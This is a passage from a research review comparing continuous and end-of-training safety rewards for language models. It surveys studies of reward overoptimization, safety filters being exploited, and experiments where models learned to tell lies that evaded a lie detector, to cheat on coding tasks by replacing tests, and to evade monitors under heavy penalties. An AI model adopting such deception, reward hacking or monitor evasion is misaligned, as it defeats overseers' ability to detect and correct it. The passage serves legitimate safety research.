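With a pass after every round, detectable drift never rises above about 1.1 units, but hidden drift keeps growing because no pass reduces it. Strong and varied proxies would make the hidden share smaller, though they would also help in a pass at the end of training.

Under these assumptions, four passes at the end do as well as a hundred spread throughout. Continuous correction has a clear advantage only if the model's behavior matters during training, or if training never ends. Subramani and Byrnes were discussing training that never ends, and so has no final safety phase. An ordinary training run has one, so the stable-cycle argument gives less support to continuous training there. A supporter could object that large drift may be harder to reverse than small drift. If so, each late pass would remove less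 than 80% of the drift, and early correction would help more than it does in the table.

### Equal flaws and unequal exploitation

The calculation leaves out the critics' main worry, that safety training may itself create hidden misbehavior. The parity argument addresses this worry only in part. It works against someone who accepts late safety training and rejects continuous training only because the signal is imperfect. It has no force against Wentworth, who could treat the parity as another reason to give up the late phase. A critic who accepts a short late phase can also reply that the amount of training matters.

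Two training schedules can use equally flawed signals and still lead to different amounts of exploitation. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that training against a monitor of a model's reasoning improved behavior under light optimization, but under heavy optimization the model learned to hide its cheating from the same flawed monitor.

How much the schedule matters depends on how exploits arise. Suppose that 1% of the detectable drift that safety training removes turns into hidden drift instead. The hundred passes remove about 90 units in total, and so do the four late passes, so either schedule adds about 0.9 units of hidden drift. Total exploitation is then also about equal under the two schedules.

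Now suppose instead that every pass gives the model a fresh 1% chance of discovering a lasting exploit. The chance of at least one discovery is then

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% for a hundred passes, and 1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 4% for four.

Four late passes would be equally risky only if the chance per pass were about 22%. Late training might come close to that if greater capability made models enormously better at finding exploits, but the evidence so far doesn't show an effect that large.

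Even an effect that large would not by itself make continuous training safer, because continuous training also applies the safety reward at the end, when the model is most capable. If a continuous schedule ends with the same four passes as the late one, it has the full risk of those passes plus any risk from the earlier training. It can be safer only if the earlier training allows a lighter final phase or makes the model less likely to look for exploits once it can find them.

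## How much optimization a safety signal can take before true safety falls

Passes of safety training often put unequal pressure on the safety signal, so comparing a hundred passes with four can be misleading. Many small updates can change a model less than a few large ones. The critics' claim that longer training leads a model to exploit more of a signal's errors therefore depends on whether "longer" means more passes or more total pressure on the signal.

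### Why training time is a poor measure

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded the first training step at which a model cheated in at least half of its attempts. They ran reinforcement learning 325 times on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In most runs, a model could get full marks by writing its own version of the function that tested its code.

The same starting model reached that point at very different steps, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. Cheating came earlier with more attempts, probably because the model came across the loophole sooner. On average, it came 96.6% later under four orderings designed to delay it than under four that were more standard. Chance also affected the timing, since even with identical settings, the median for five runs differed from the median for five others by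 24% on average.

Longer training sometimes has little effect on cheating. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda extended training on a set of easy programming problems from 400 steps to 800. The rate of cheating stayed almost the same, which they took as a sign that training had already converged.

In other settings, a few hundred extra training steps do serious damage. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Their gold scores came from a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much. On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22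 points between its peak and step 600.

The researchers then repeated the training but ignored about half of the criteria, chosen at random, at each step. The gold score on science questions peaked slightly higher and fell by only 16 points over the same 600 steps. The model had less opportunity to exploit any one criterion.

Within a single setup, more training steps often mean more exploitation. But step count is a poor measure for comparing how much optimization pressure a signal has been under in different setups, such as late and continuous safety training.

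### Measuring distance instead

Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by how far training had moved the model. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold scorer instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

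They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a request and developers keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change which answers users see, so it also has a KL divergence from the original model:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10.0.

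The researchers defined distance as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the initial one:

d = √KL(π ‖ π_init).

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root, d, behaves more like an ordinary distance. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so within one such run the two are almost interchangeable.

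Two simple formulas fit the gold score, R, measured from its starting value:

- R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling
- R(d) = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here, a describes how much true quality the model gains as it moves, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The two methods have different values of a and b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold for very small distances, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

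Larger reward models could take more optimization. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* was about the same for reward models of every size, while the coefficient *b* fell smoothly as size increased. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

The size of the model in training made little difference. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was about the same. This is only weak evidence against the argument that a reward is easier to exploit late in training because the model is more capable by then. The researchers compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate a judge.

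Gao and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a KL penalty will make long training safe. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so a stronger penalty just stopped the model earlier on the same curve. At a given distance, models with a penalty scored higher on the small reward model without getting higher gold scores, so they looked better than they were. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their settings, but Liu and colleagues later also found that a KL penalty did not prevent the fall in true quality.

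### Brief and off-policy training can overshoot too

Overoptimization can occur even when a model doesn't search for high-scoring answers of its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed set of ranked summaries. They used direct preference optimization and two related methods, all of which train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one as a stand-in for the gold score.

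The formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. In runs that allowed large movements, the 6.9-billion-parameter model usually performed best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse. Even a short safety phase can therefore overoptimize. The smallest models overoptimized almost immediately, which again suggests that weaker models are not safer to train against a flawed signal.

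### How data limits the useful distance

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

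K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and σ is the spread of true rewards. The quantity p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new request, so it describes how well comparisons carry over between requests.

One term inside the minimum reflects how far the model has moved. Moving K nats from the original model is roughly like choosing the best of e^K answers, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution tends to be about σ√(2 ln m) above average. The other term reflects the limited number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given request. Once the model has moved far enough to pick the best of those, the comparisons contain no information to guide it further.

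With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the limit on useful distance is about 7.6 nats. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit only to 8.3 nats. Each additional nat of useful optimization requires about 2.7 times as much data.

To test the rule, the researchers used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each reward model could reach on new requests. With noise-free labels, a curve proportional to √(ln M), plus a constant, explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, a curve in ln M fit almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the square-root form.

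These experiments measured general quality and selected among answers a model had already written, rather than training a model against the reward. The theory also predicts that gains will level off, not that true quality will fall. Still, the limit comes from the data behind the signal, regardless of when developers apply the signal, so using the same safety reward model at five stages of training doesn't provide five times as much useful optimization.

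A limit on KL divergence also offers less protection if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the probability of an error falls slowly with its size (heavy tails), some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original model. If the probability falls quickly (light tails), relaxing the KL penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily good.

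Suppose one answer in a million gets a score 1,000 points too high. Raising the share of such answers to 1% adds about 10 points to the average reward but increases the KL divergence from the original model by only 0.08 nats, so a KL penalty would barely discourage it. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails. A safety classifier whose score always lies between 0 and 1 cannot make errors this large, so the problem mainly concerns reward models whose scores have no upper limit.

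### Five stages that each look acceptable

A worked example shows how a continuous safety reward could go too far without any one stage appearing to. Take the formula for reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5:

R(d) = d(1 − 0.5 ln d).

True safety, treated here as the gold score, rises to a peak of 1.36 at d = 2.72 (7.4 nats). It then falls back to its starting level at d = 7.39 (54.6 nats), and further optimization leaves the model less safe than when it started.

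Small changes in b have a large effect. Reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4, as a larger reward model might, moves the peak from 2.72 to 4.48 and raises the best score to 1.79.

Suppose developers apply the same safety signal at five stages. At the start of each stage, they reset the reference model for the KL penalty to the latest version of the model. Each stage then moves the model 2.72 from its reference, the best distance for a single run. The model's total distance from the original depends on whether the stages move it in the same direction.

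| Safety training | Total distance | KL (nats) | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage of 2.72 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Five stages of 0.54, same direction | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Five stages of 2.72, independent directions | 6.1 | 37 | 0.6 |
| Five stages of 2.72, same direction | 13.6 | 185 | −4.1 |

If the five stages move the model in independent directions, the squared distances add up, as they do for the sides of a right triangle, and more than half of the best possible gain disappears. If all five push the same way, the distances themselves add up, and the model ends up much less safe than it began. Measuring only the distance traveled within each stage would miss the problem in both cases.

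This example is only an illustration. KL divergences do not strictly add up across stages, Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to single runs, and real distances and scores may differ from these. The example also assumes that the signal never changes. If developers trained an equally good reward model on fresh data before each stage, an extension of the formula by Gao and colleagues would give a total of 6.8 instead of −4.1.

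An unchanged signal has the same blind spots at every stage, so the stages could plausibly all push the model in the same direction. But once a model satisfies the signal, more training on it has little left to change, so later stages would probably move the model less than the first. Capability training between stages may also undo some of the earlier movement. The second row of the table offers the most support for a continuous safety reward. In that row, five gentle stages do no more harm than a single stage that covers the same total distance, at least if this curve is all that matters.

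### When capability training also moves the model

Total KL divergence is a bad way to check which row of the table a real model is in, because capability training changes the model too. The divergence adds up over every token of an answer. If learning mathematics changes a model's writing by 0.01 nats per token, the total for a 2,000-token answer is 20 nats. That is well past the peak in the example, although the model may not have exploited the safety signal. By comparison, raising refusals from 50% to 99% in the earlier example took only 0.64 nats.

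Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different training methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning increased the divergence far more than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the true score, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter the model's behavior substantially.

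This makes comparisons between late and continuous training especially misleading. Under a continuous safety reward, a model learns most of its abilities while the reward is active, so it will end up far from its starting point whatever the safety reward does. In a separate late phase, most of the movement comes from safety training. Putting both total distances into the same formula would make continuous training look far worse simply because its total includes everything else the model learned.

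A fairer test would compare two runs with the same starting model, data and capability rewards, one with the safety term and one without it. The distance between the two resulting models, measured on requests where safety matters, is then

d_safety = √KL(π_with ‖ π_without).

Two runs can also differ by chance, as the varied results of Deng and colleagues suggest. Developers would therefore need to repeat the run that has no safety term, using a different random seed, to see how much of the distance is due to chance.

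With independent labels of true safety, developers could plot safety against d_safety for several late and continuous schedules. If the continuous schedules were less safe at the same d_safety, applying the reward early would be doing some harm that distance doesn't explain. d_safety would still count harmless changes, such as a more apologetic tone. The experiment would also be expensive, so developers would probably have to use small models.

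### Stopping before true safety falls

If true safety rises and then falls, stopping at the right moment would capture most of the benefit. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop in small simulated worlds, such as grids, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. The true reward ended up below its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments with different worlds and proxy rewards, and never fell in the rest.

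They explain this geometrically, describing an agent's behavior as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the point that way. If the proxy and the true reward point in directions less than 90 degrees apart, both rise at first. But there are limits to how often an agent can take each action, so the point eventually reaches a boundary and has to move along it. The new direction may lower the true reward, and the same can happen at each further boundary.

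The same picture gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. When training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The true reward could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the direction of movement, and it could start to fall once that angle passes 90 degrees. This happens when

cos φ < sin θ.

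Developers should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, that threshold is half the maximum. With a better proxy, where θ is only 10 degrees, they can continue until the gain per unit of distance drops to 17% of the maximum.

The early-stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most of them would still be rising. In roughly four out of five experiments, true reward never fell even without the rule, so stopping early could only lose reward.

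Brief safety training has the same drawback. It limits the damage from a bad signal but leaves some safety unlearned when the signal is good. Weighing these effects against each other takes an estimate of θ, which for a language model requires independent labels of true safety.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method, based on earlier work by Moskovitz and colleagues, for choosing when to stop training. Developers first train a model several times without a KL penalty and note the proxy score at which the gold score peaks in each run. They then train the final model only until it reaches the lowest of these proxy scores.

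This method measures optimization pressure by the proxy score instead of by steps or distance. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when measured this way than by KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score before it peaked. The proxy score may therefore be a better basis than steps or distance for comparing late and continuous schedules. However, a limit set from late trial runs might not suit a half-trained model, which could get the same score with very different text.

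Another option is to watch a held-out test and stop when the results get worse. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared this with stopping every run at a fixed point, in a simulation that assumed 60% of runs would eventually overoptimize. Stopping after two consecutive declines cut short 1.5% of the healthy runs, while a fixed stopping point cut short 64.5%. The exact numbers mean little because the training curves were simulated. But a safety phase of fixed length also stops at a set point, whether or not the model is still getting safer.

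### When another reward exploits the safety signal

Pressure on the safety signal can come from a reward unrelated to safety, as well as from training the model to raise the safety score. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied systems that write many answers, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and return the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. They call it safety hacking when the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

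In the worst case, the unsafe answers that the filter misses score higher than every safe answer. If these missed answers make up 1% of all answers, a system that writes 100 answers and returns the highest-scoring one will return an unsafe answer 63% of the time. With 500 answers, it will do so 99% of the time. The filter's error rate stays the same, but choosing from more answers by reward makes the system more likely to return one of its errors.

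The researchers prove that something similar can happen even with a filter and a reward model that are very accurate on average. This happens when unsafe answers that pass the filter are more likely than safe ones to get extremely high rewards. The chance of returning an unsafe answer then approaches 100% as the number of answers grows.

They also tested the effect on 714 harmful requests, with a 7-billion-parameter model writing 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, filtered the answers, and a separate classifier provided the labels for true safety. With the reward model Beaver scoring the answers, the unsafe share of returned answers rose from 9.1% with one answer to 13.4% with 256. No safe answer had passed the filter in only 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, at least one safe answer had passed, but an unsafe one scored higher.

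The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the answers, the filter and the safety labels the same. With Skywork, more search reduced the unsafe share, to 6.8%. Whether search exploited the filter's mistakes therefore depended on the reward model, which played no part in the filtering. A method that kept the selection closer to the original mix of answers reduced safety hacking with Beaver, but with Skywork it raised the unsafe share from 6.8% to 8.7% because it limited a search that was favoring safe answers.

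The experiment did not train a model, so it is not direct evidence about early and late training. But capability training could push a model to exploit a safety filter in the same way, as the task reward did in the earlier detector example, even though the detector reduced unsafe behavior overall. The safety signal may then be under much more pressure than its weight in training suggests. This also limits what we can learn from d_safety, because adding a filter may move the model only slightly while shifting its remaining unsafe behavior to the kind that the filter misses.

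Developers can check for this risk beforehand by labeling a sample of outputs that pass the filter and seeing whether unsafe ones are more common among those with the highest capability scores. If they are, more capability training is likely to make the filter's mistakes more frequent. If the highest-scoring outputs are mostly safe, more training may make those mistakes rarer.

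## When a model learns the intended behavior and when it learns to satisfy the detector

Training makes a detector's mistakes more common only if the model can come across outputs that score better because of them. The same safety signal can therefore affect a model very differently in pretraining, where the signal usually labels fixed text, than in reinforcement learning, where it scores the model's own outputs.

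### Fixed text and the model's own outputs

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 documents are unsafe and a classifier removes 45 of them. Five of the remaining 955 documents, or about 0.5%, are unsafe. A model trained on this text will learn to produce roughly that share of unsafe text. Training on the same documents ten more times may lead the model to memorize some of them, but it won't add any unsafe documents.

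Now suppose developers use the classifier to reward the model's own writing, starting from the same 0.5%. If the unsafe outputs that the classifier misses get slightly more reward than safe ones, every round of training makes them slightly more likely. If each round raises their odds by 5%, they will make up about 41% of the model's output after 100 rounds and 99% after 200.

The share of missed outputs grows only because they receive more reward than safe ones. If the rewards were equal, that share would stay at 0.5% however long training lasted. The extra reward can come from the classifier itself, if it gives some unsafe outputs unusually high safety scores, or from another reward signal, for example when an unsafe shortcut makes a task easier.

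The stages of a continuous safety reward therefore carry different risks. Filtering or tagging pretraining text involves no search. Tan and colleagues' method brings search into pretraining, but only weakly at first, because the model's own attempts rarely win early on. Reflection AI has a model write several answers and fine-tunes on those a judge accepts, which lies somewhere in between. A single round can only select among answers the model already gives. If developers repeated the process with each new version of the model, answers that fooled the judge could become more common with each round, much as in reinforcement learning.

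Models can still overoptimize when trained on fixed data, as Rafailov and colleagues found with ranked summaries. But fixed data seems to make it much less likely that a model will learn to tell the unsafe outputs a detector catches from the ones it misses.

### An experiment with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this fairly directly, using the same kind of detector with both on-policy and off-policy training. They built a dataset of about 65,000 requests, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. They counted an answer as deceptive if the background facts directly contradicted it. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's AI whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the background facts include a glitch that recommended unsuitable content to children.

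The lie detector was a simple classifier that read a language model's internal activity at the end of an answer. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples. They could choose what share of lies it caught by moving its threshold, but catching more lies also meant more false alarms. To catch over 99% of lies, the detector had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers.

The researchers then gave every answer in the rest of the dataset a reward:

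- +2 for a lie that the detector missed
- +1 for the truth
- −1 for a lie that the detector caught

The scheme represents a cheap labeler who prefers a plausible lie to the truth, backed by an expensive expert who reviews whatever the detector flags. A simulated labeler used the Bradley-Terry formula to choose between two answers to each request, preferring an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time. The detector affected training only through these choices.

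The off-policy method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs of answers. The on-policy method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes eight answers to each request and training favors the ones that a reward model scores highest. The reward model was trained on the same pairs, so both methods started with the same information. Most experiments used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and some used Llama models with 1 and 3 billion. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

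With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly with the detector's accuracy. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the 8-billion-parameter model ended up lying in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies. With a more accurate detector, the model became mostly honest. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector accuracy, and that rate rose only gradually as the detector got worse.

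Three of the runs show the contrast. The third column, calculated from the labeler's percentages, gives the share of comparisons that a lie would win.

| Method | Lies the detector caught | Comparisons won by the lie | Lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |

In the last run, the truth won most of the comparisons, so a model that merely copied the labeler's preferences would have told the truth most of the time. The average rewards also favored honesty. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie told without regard to the detector earns

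2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

on average, while the truth always earns 1. Lying at random therefore pays only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At 57%, the average lie earned 0.29. The model lied anyway because it had learned to tell the kind of lie that earned 2.

Cundy and Gleave think DPO models mostly failed to learn to get lies past the detector because they saw only one fixed pair of answers per request. That makes it hard to work out what distinguishes the lies that pass. The models seem to have learned mainly how often labelers preferred lies overall.

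The 85% figure doesn't predict the result of ordinary safety training, because the scheme deliberately rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, and a plain safety classifier adds no such bonus. Similar incentives can still arise, since human raters sometimes prefer a pleasing falsehood and task rewards sometimes reinforce shortcuts. The models had also already been through chat training and were fairly honest to begin with, an advantage that a model early in training would lack. The 8-billion-parameter model lied in 22% of its answers before the experiment, but many of those lies were trivial or came in examples where the background facts included someone forcing the AI to lie.

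### What kept the on-policy models honest

A more accurate detector may have helped partly because it left the reward model too few undetected lies to learn what they have in common. If the detector catches 95% of lies, only one in 20 earns the high reward. When Cundy and Gleave used a stronger reward model, trained on the actual rewards instead of on preferences, the detector had to be more accurate before the trained model became honest.

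The rarity of missed lies is probably not the whole explanation. When the detector's catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, the stronger reward model's success at recognizing missed lies rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the trained model's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%.

But if rarity matters at all, it counts somewhat against applying an unchanged detector at every stage, because each stage would produce more labeled examples of the same mistakes. If developers pooled those examples to train the reward model, it might eventually have enough of them to learn from.

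A KL penalty also helped, which at first seems to conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, weak penalties led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while strong penalties reduced lying toward zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. For DPO, the strength made no significant difference.

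The findings are compatible if a KL penalty only limits how far a model moves from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality rose before it fell, so stopping early also gave up some improvement. Cundy and Gleave began with a fairly honest model, so keeping it close to its starting point kept it honest.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) repeated the on-policy experiment with larger models and held the KL divergence from the starting model at about 0.15. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend was weaker with less accurate detectors. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier pattern.

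This is evidence that a more capable model does not always exploit a flawed signal more. But when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were better at learning the labeler's preference for undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began, which more than offset this. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, they could not separate the effect of the starting model's honesty from that of the reward model's preference for lies. So the improvement with size came partly from honesty that the detector did not provide. They also ran few experiments with the largest model.

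The importance of the starting model's honesty is a reason to wait until a model is honest before training it against a detector. It is also a reason to use methods that make the model honest earlier in training, including safety work on pretraining text.

In the same experiments, a detector trained on answers by other companies' models was much less reliable on answers by the model in training. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a threshold set to catch most lies, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers as lies. If detectors do as badly on the output of partly trained models, developers would need a new detector for each stage of training.

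### Which behavior changes first

Defenders of training on a detector's score argue that a model should learn the intended behavior first. Training works on the variation that already exists in a model's outputs. If a detector is accurate, nearly all the variation in its scores comes from real differences in behavior, so training should mostly change the behavior.

If a model attempts a task 200 times and an accurate detector flags 100 attempts as cheating, the 100 that pass might include 99 honest attempts and one cheat that the detector missed. Training makes all 100 more likely, so honest work gets 99 times as much reinforcement as undetected cheating.

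The argument can be made more exact. Write the score as S = A + B, where A reflects how the model really behaved and B reflects the detector's errors. A small step of reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each output by roughly e^(ηS), where η is the size of the step, and then rescales the results. The average of any quantity X changes by about

η × Cov(X, S).

If real behavior (A) and the error (B) vary independently, real behavior improves by η Var(A) and the error grows by η Var(B). If A accounts for 99% of the variance in the score, 99% of the rise in score is real improvement in behavior. The same ratio limits the damage from simple noise.

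The formula describes a single step, but the ratio changes as training goes on. In the example, the flagged attempts gradually disappear, leaving 99% honest work and 1% undetected cheating, all with the same score, so the detector no longer has any influence. If cheating also earns more task reward than honest work, that difference now drives the training. The argument is therefore strongest early in a run and weakens as the run continues, which limits its use in defending a continuous safety reward. It does support light training against an accurate detector, early or late.

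The argument also assumes that honest behavior and undetected cheating are about equally easy to learn. Cheating may be easier if one simple trick fools the detector on many problems, since solving them honestly can require a different solution for each. A very capable model could also reason about how to fool the detector instead of finding a way by chance. And the argument doesn't apply if developers adjust the model's weights directly to lower the detector's output, because this kind of training doesn't depend on which behaviors the model tries.

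### When a detector's mistakes form a pattern

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda tested how much the pattern matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on by replacing the tests. Some runs used real monitors, either judge models or classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Others used simulated monitors, which took the correct label for each answer and flipped a fixed share of the labels at random.

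The simulated monitors, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, did as well as or better than real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. In most runs with the standard real monitors, the model learned to cheat. The simulated monitors make mistakes at random, so no kind of cheating gets through more often than any other. Real monitors make the same mistakes repeatedly, so a model can learn which kinds of cheating they miss.

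In this experiment, a successful cheat earned 3.5 points, minus 3 if the monitor caught it. With a 90% chance of getting caught, cheating averaged 0.8 points. An honest attempt averaged about 1.25 points, even though the model solved only about 35% of the problems at that stage. The model would only have to find a kind of cheat that the monitor caught less than 75% of the time for cheating to score higher on average than honest work.

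The monitors that read the model's internal activity failed in two steps. At first, cheating got through because of mistakes the monitors had made from the start. The model's internal activity changed in ways that caused new mistakes only after cheating had become common. Short training might therefore avoid the new mistakes but not the original ones.

Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the monitor affected the reward. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more often, but they also made the model more likely to learn to evade the monitor, as heavy pressure had with the reasoning monitor in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). At their most extreme setting, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. When penalties were weak and infrequent, the model learned to cheat without evading the monitor, because the occasional penalty reduced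 its reward by less than cheating increased it.

Applying a safety signal throughout training at a low weight may give the model little reason to exploit it, but the signal may also fail to prevent unsafe behavior if another part of training strongly rewards that behavior.

An alternative to penalizing flagged answers was to drop them from training. With monitors that read the model's internal activity, this prevented the later change in that activity, although the model still exploited the monitor's original mistakes. This result partly supports proposals like *Consent-Based RL*, in which a judge only accepts or rejects episodes. With judge models, dropping flagged answers brought no benefit.

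Making honest work more rewarding also made the model less likely to learn to cheat. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on easier ones. The equivalent in safety training would be to choose requests that the model can answer both safely and well, so that unsafe answers offer less advantage.

In a separate task, the model wrote short biographies and earned extra reward by adding invented facts. An ordinary judge did nothing to stop this, but combining a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging, and easier biography subjects suppressed it fully. Whether the model learned the intended behavior depended on choices developers can make, but here they could choose well only because they already knew what the misbehavior looked like.

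*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a more favorable case, in which a detector of a model's internal beliefs was used to reward the model for dealing with its own invented facts. Hallucinations fell by 58%. During training, the detector read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not alter what the detector read. The detector was still as accurate on the trained model. Invented facts may also be easier to train away than cheating, because the model gains less by keeping them.

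### Learning to be safe only in familiar situations

A model can also learn what a safety signal rewards without exploiting the signal's mistakes, and still behave badly elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on situations like those in their blackmail tests, and it improved on those tests but not on a broader assessment. The model seems to have learned what to do in one kind of situation but not much about why. Nothing suggests that it had learned to fool a judge.

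In a test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training had apparently tied good behavior partly to the Claude character. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with much better safety results, gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what it itself believed.

In one of the study's reinforcement learning experiments, Kutasov and colleagues took tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in a chat. They kept the requests the same but added longer, more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request. Mixing these tasks into training made misbehavior fall faster on tests where the model acts on its own with tools. The effect was small, but it came from broadening the situations in which the model earned the reward.

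These methods address gaps in what safety training covers, not the gaming of rewards. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in an environment that encourages it. So the good results from ethical advice and stories are not evidence that a model with sound principles would not exploit a detector's blind spots. Cundy and Gleave's model started out fairly honest but exploited them once undetected lies received a higher reward.

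More recent experience at the same company is also less encouraging about coverage. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's general assessment, not an experiment, and it doesn't compare early training with late. It probably deserves more weight than the success of any one dataset, because it draws on many attempts, including work on newer models.

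If narrow coverage is the problem, applying a safety reward at more stages of training will not solve it unless the reward also covers more kinds of situations. For example, scoring the same chats from the start of pretraining would not have filled the gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training on tool use.

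## What experiments on early and late safety training show

Several teams have trained otherwise similar models but introduced safety training at different points. Almost all of these experiments used labeled or rewritten text for the safety training and did not reward the model's own outputs. They are therefore better evidence on whether early safety training lasts than on whether it teaches a model to game a safety reward.

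### Feedback throughout pretraining or only near the end

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of text and automatically scored every sentence or line of it. A classifier called Detoxify scored toxicity. In two other tasks, a detector counted pieces of personal information, such as phone numbers, and a style checker counted departures from Python's official style guide.

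They compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the scores:

- Filtering drops documents with a poor average score.
- Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, and the finished model then writes its text after a "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training makes the tokens of badly scored sentences less likely.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's weight in training by e^(score/β), so that well-scored sentences count for more.
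- Advantage-weighted regression does much the same, but first subtracts the score that the model itself predicted.

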